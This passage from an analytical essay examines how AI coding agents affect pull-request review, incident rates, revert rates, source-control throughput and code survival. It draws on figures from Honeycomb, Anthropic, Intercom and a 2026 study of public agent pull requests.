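The other cause could be lower-quality drafts, which is how Pipeline Mag interprets the figures. If agents submit work that is less finished, each pull request needs more repair, however many reviewers there are. By a rough calculation, of 1,000 pull requests before adoption, reviewers would have sent back 130 and passed 870 without asking for changes. Of the 1,230 after adoption, they would send back about 308 and pass 922. The number passed the first time would have grown by only 6%, close to the flat count of finished issues.

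But reviewers may also have become stricter. Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer who described a new rule, introduced after AI-generated commits caused outages, that senior engineers must approve AI-generated code. Only one senior person could approve changes on the project, and that person got to the junior's work about once a week. Under such a rule, reviews take longer and reviewers send back more pull requests even if the code is no worse.

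The right response depends on the cause. If volume is the problem, the team can start fewer agents or add reviewers. If the drafts are poor, it should improve the agents' instructions and have an agent repair each change before a person opens it. If the approval rule is the problem, it can let more people approve. The firm-level averages that Pipeline Mag describes don't show which cause is responsible, and more than one probably contributes.

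Sign-off rules like this are understandable after an outage, but they fit event-triggered agents badly. The rule in the interview responds to junior engineers merging code they don't fully understand by having someone more experienced judge it. An event-triggered run has no junior engineer, so a senior engineer would have to approve every pull request it opens. Agents at the shop open 30 pull requests a day, which would take a senior engineer ten hours to approve at 20 minutes each. The shop could keep the rule for the code that caused the outage, where a second review would help most.

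The firms had hardly tried having agents review code instead. About 80% of them used some AI review tool by March 2026, but those tools took part in only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of review comments. Chen and Stratton's results are therefore weak evidence against Monperrus's proposal to let agents do the reviewing.

These results also provide little evidence about event triggers. The data end in the month Cursor launched Automations. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton dated a firm's adoption of AI from its first business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, both of which developers used interactively. Jellyfish has reported that pull requests made entirely by agents were still few, though growing very fast. The results are best read as evidence about AI coding in general, at firms that were new to agents.

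### Honeycomb's merges and incidents

Neither group of economists followed the code after release to see what broke. *30 to 70 PRs a Day* does this for one company, Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software. In August 2025 its founders asked everyone to try to double their productivity within a year. By April 2026, engineers were merging about 74 pull requests on the busiest weekday, up from about 30 in early 2025.

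Honeycomb qualifies this number. The busiest days are Wednesdays, when the company holds no meetings, and the average over all days is about half as high. During the same months, the company also hired engineers, moved people to new projects where AI helps more, and improved its internal tools. After February, the median engineer merged about 45% more, while the most productive engineers gained far more. Honeycomb considers itself an outlier and cites a study by the research firm DX of roughly 400 companies, in which AI use rose 65% and pull requests only about 8%.

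Incidents at Honeycomb also rose, from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026.

| | 2024 average | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the quarter | 18.5 | 32 | 53 |
| Incidents, compared with the baseline | 1 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Merged pull requests, compared with the baseline | 1 | about 2.5 | about 2.5 |
| Incidents per merged pull request, compared with the baseline | 1 | about 0.7 | about 1.1 |

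Honeycomb's conclusion that incidents grow roughly in proportion to the number of changes fairly describes the whole period. But between the two quarters of 2026, incidents rose by two thirds while merges stayed about level, so something else probably contributed. Faults from the winter's changes may have surfaced only in the spring. The product had also grown, from 0.97 million lines at the end of 2024 to about 2.1 million in July, so there was more code that could fail. With so few incidents, part of the rise may also be chance.

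None of the incidents was a disaster such as a deleted database. Honeycomb credits protections it had before the agents, including feature flags, narrow permissions and barriers that stop a fault in one component from spreading to others. It aims to limit the harm from each failure rather than the number of failures. That is reasonable, but people still have to deal with four incidents a week, and the company acknowledges the strain on those teams. AI helped them find the cause quickly in some cases and misled them with a confident wrong answer in others.

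Honeycomb also admits that merged pull requests are an input, not the product. It reports more changes and more failures but gives no figures for features delivered or customers' experience, so its case doesn't show how much more useful the software became.

Honeycomb lets no agent approve a pull request, whereas Intercom's agent approves 19%. Before letting agents approve any, Honeycomb wants written rules that an agent can check, fast tests, and monitoring that links each problem to the change that caused it. In another Honeycomb post, the author suggests that review may be a bottleneck because the work matters. Knowing what is changing, keeping up with the system's structure and agreeing on plans all take time, and the author would spend the hours that agents save on more of this. On that view, a slowdown at review isn't necessarily waste.

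### An agent that starts from a ticket

Honeycomb's most relevant figures for event-triggered work are for a separate agent, which the company calls its autobot. It starts when somebody assigns it a ticket in Linear or mentions it in a review. It then writes the change with no person in the session, and engineers review the result.

| 2026 | Merged pull requests by the agent | Share of all merges |
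|---|---|---|
| April (from the 23rd) | 3 | 0.3% |
| May | 13 | 1.7% |
| June (four weeks) | 70 | 8.4% |

The growth is fast, and many engineers contributed to it. The 63 changes that record who triggered them came from 23 engineers. However, the changes are small. The agent had added about 5,500 lines since April, which is fewer than 60 per merge and 0.3% of the code.

These merges don't seem to have increased the total. Pull requests without signs of AI fell to 211 in the same four weeks, from more than 400 a month in 2025, while overall merges stayed at about twice the 2025 level. Honeycomb calls this substitution. Engineers handed the agent work they would otherwise have done themselves or with an agent on their own screen. This can still save them time, but a count of merges doesn't measure that.

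The autobot is also easier to supervise than an agent started by an alert, because a person asked for each change and knows why it exists. Honeycomb's experience shows that engineers will accept small changes from an unwatched agent, but the company reports no incident figures for the autobot's changes alone, so it isn't yet clear how often they fail.

### Anthropic's better record

The Claude Code team at Anthropic more than doubled its merges from June to September 2026, while the share it reverted fell by over 40%. If incidents grew in proportion to the number of changes, as Honeycomb suggests, the share of bad changes should have stayed the same.

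The two records are hard to compare because Anthropic counts reverts and Honeycomb counts incidents. When the Claude Code team switches off a faulty feature with its flag, the fault doesn't appear in the revert rate. Anthropic also gives only the relative change in that rate, and a fall from 2% to 1.2% would matter much more than one from 0.5% to 0.3%.

Anthropic's improvement would be much more convincing if it lasted for a year. Honeycomb's result looked nearly as good over about the same length of time, with about 30% fewer incidents per merge in the first quarter of 2026 than in 2024, but the advantage was gone by the next quarter.

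Even so, the figures are evidence that a team can merge far more without a matching rise in bad changes, though the cause is less clear. Help Net Security points out that the automated reviews were part of a broader process that includes human approval. The team also reviews code with its own company's models, which it helps to sell and which probably improved over the summer. A customer who buys Claude Ship gets the review agents but not the rest of the team's process.

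Intercom's results offer some support from outside Anthropic. Honeycomb reports that Intercom's downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, which leaves about a third of the earlier downtime per deployment. Honeycomb attributes this to the written rules and checks Intercom had built up before it let agents approve anything.

Anthropic reports that as its merges per day grew more than tenfold, source control, the system that stores the code and combines everybody's changes, became its biggest development bottleneck. The company replaced it with a system of its own within five months.

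Source control can limit how many changes a team merges. Many teams test each change against the newest main code before merging it, so that two changes that work separately can't break each other. If a test run takes ten minutes and changes go through one at a time, the team can merge at most 144 a day. Testing changes in groups raises the limit, but then one faulty change can hold up its whole group. Anthropic's 30,000 merges a day come to about one every three seconds. Few teams will need to rebuild their source control, but if a team removes human review, the next slowest stage will probably limit its pace.

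### How long agents' code lasts

A merged change can still be wasted work if somebody has to rewrite it the following week. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) covers 111,969 public pull requests from June to August 2025, about 91,000 from five coding agents and the rest from people. It tracks what happened to the merged code after three days, one week and three weeks.

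The survival rate is the share of added lines that remain unchanged. If an agent adds 40 lines and 30 are unchanged three weeks later, the rate is 75%. The churn rate measures how much of the code in the same files somebody later added or changed. Agents' contributions were associated with more churn than people's.

This is consistent with agents delivering less finished work, but the projects also differed. About 75% of Codex's pull requests went to repositories with no stars, compared with about 40% of people's. Many of these repositories are probably small personal projects in their first weeks, when code changes constantly no matter who wrote it. The pull requests also differed in size, with a median of 376 changed lines for Claude Code and about 60 for people. A fairer test would compare agents' and people's changes of similar size within the same project.

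Lines can also change for reasons other than poor quality. The measure counts a line as gone even if somebody only renames a variable in it. When an agent can rewrite a function in minutes, a team may reasonably replace code it would once have kept. And three weeks is too short to test Zechner's prediction that small mistakes add up over a long time.

Code that stays can also be wrong. The shop's 30 tests that expect the wrong discount total would have a 100% survival rate until an engineer corrected the rounding. A shop deciding whether its nightly automation was worth running would learn more by counting how many of the automation's tests later caught a real fault and how many an engineer had to delete.
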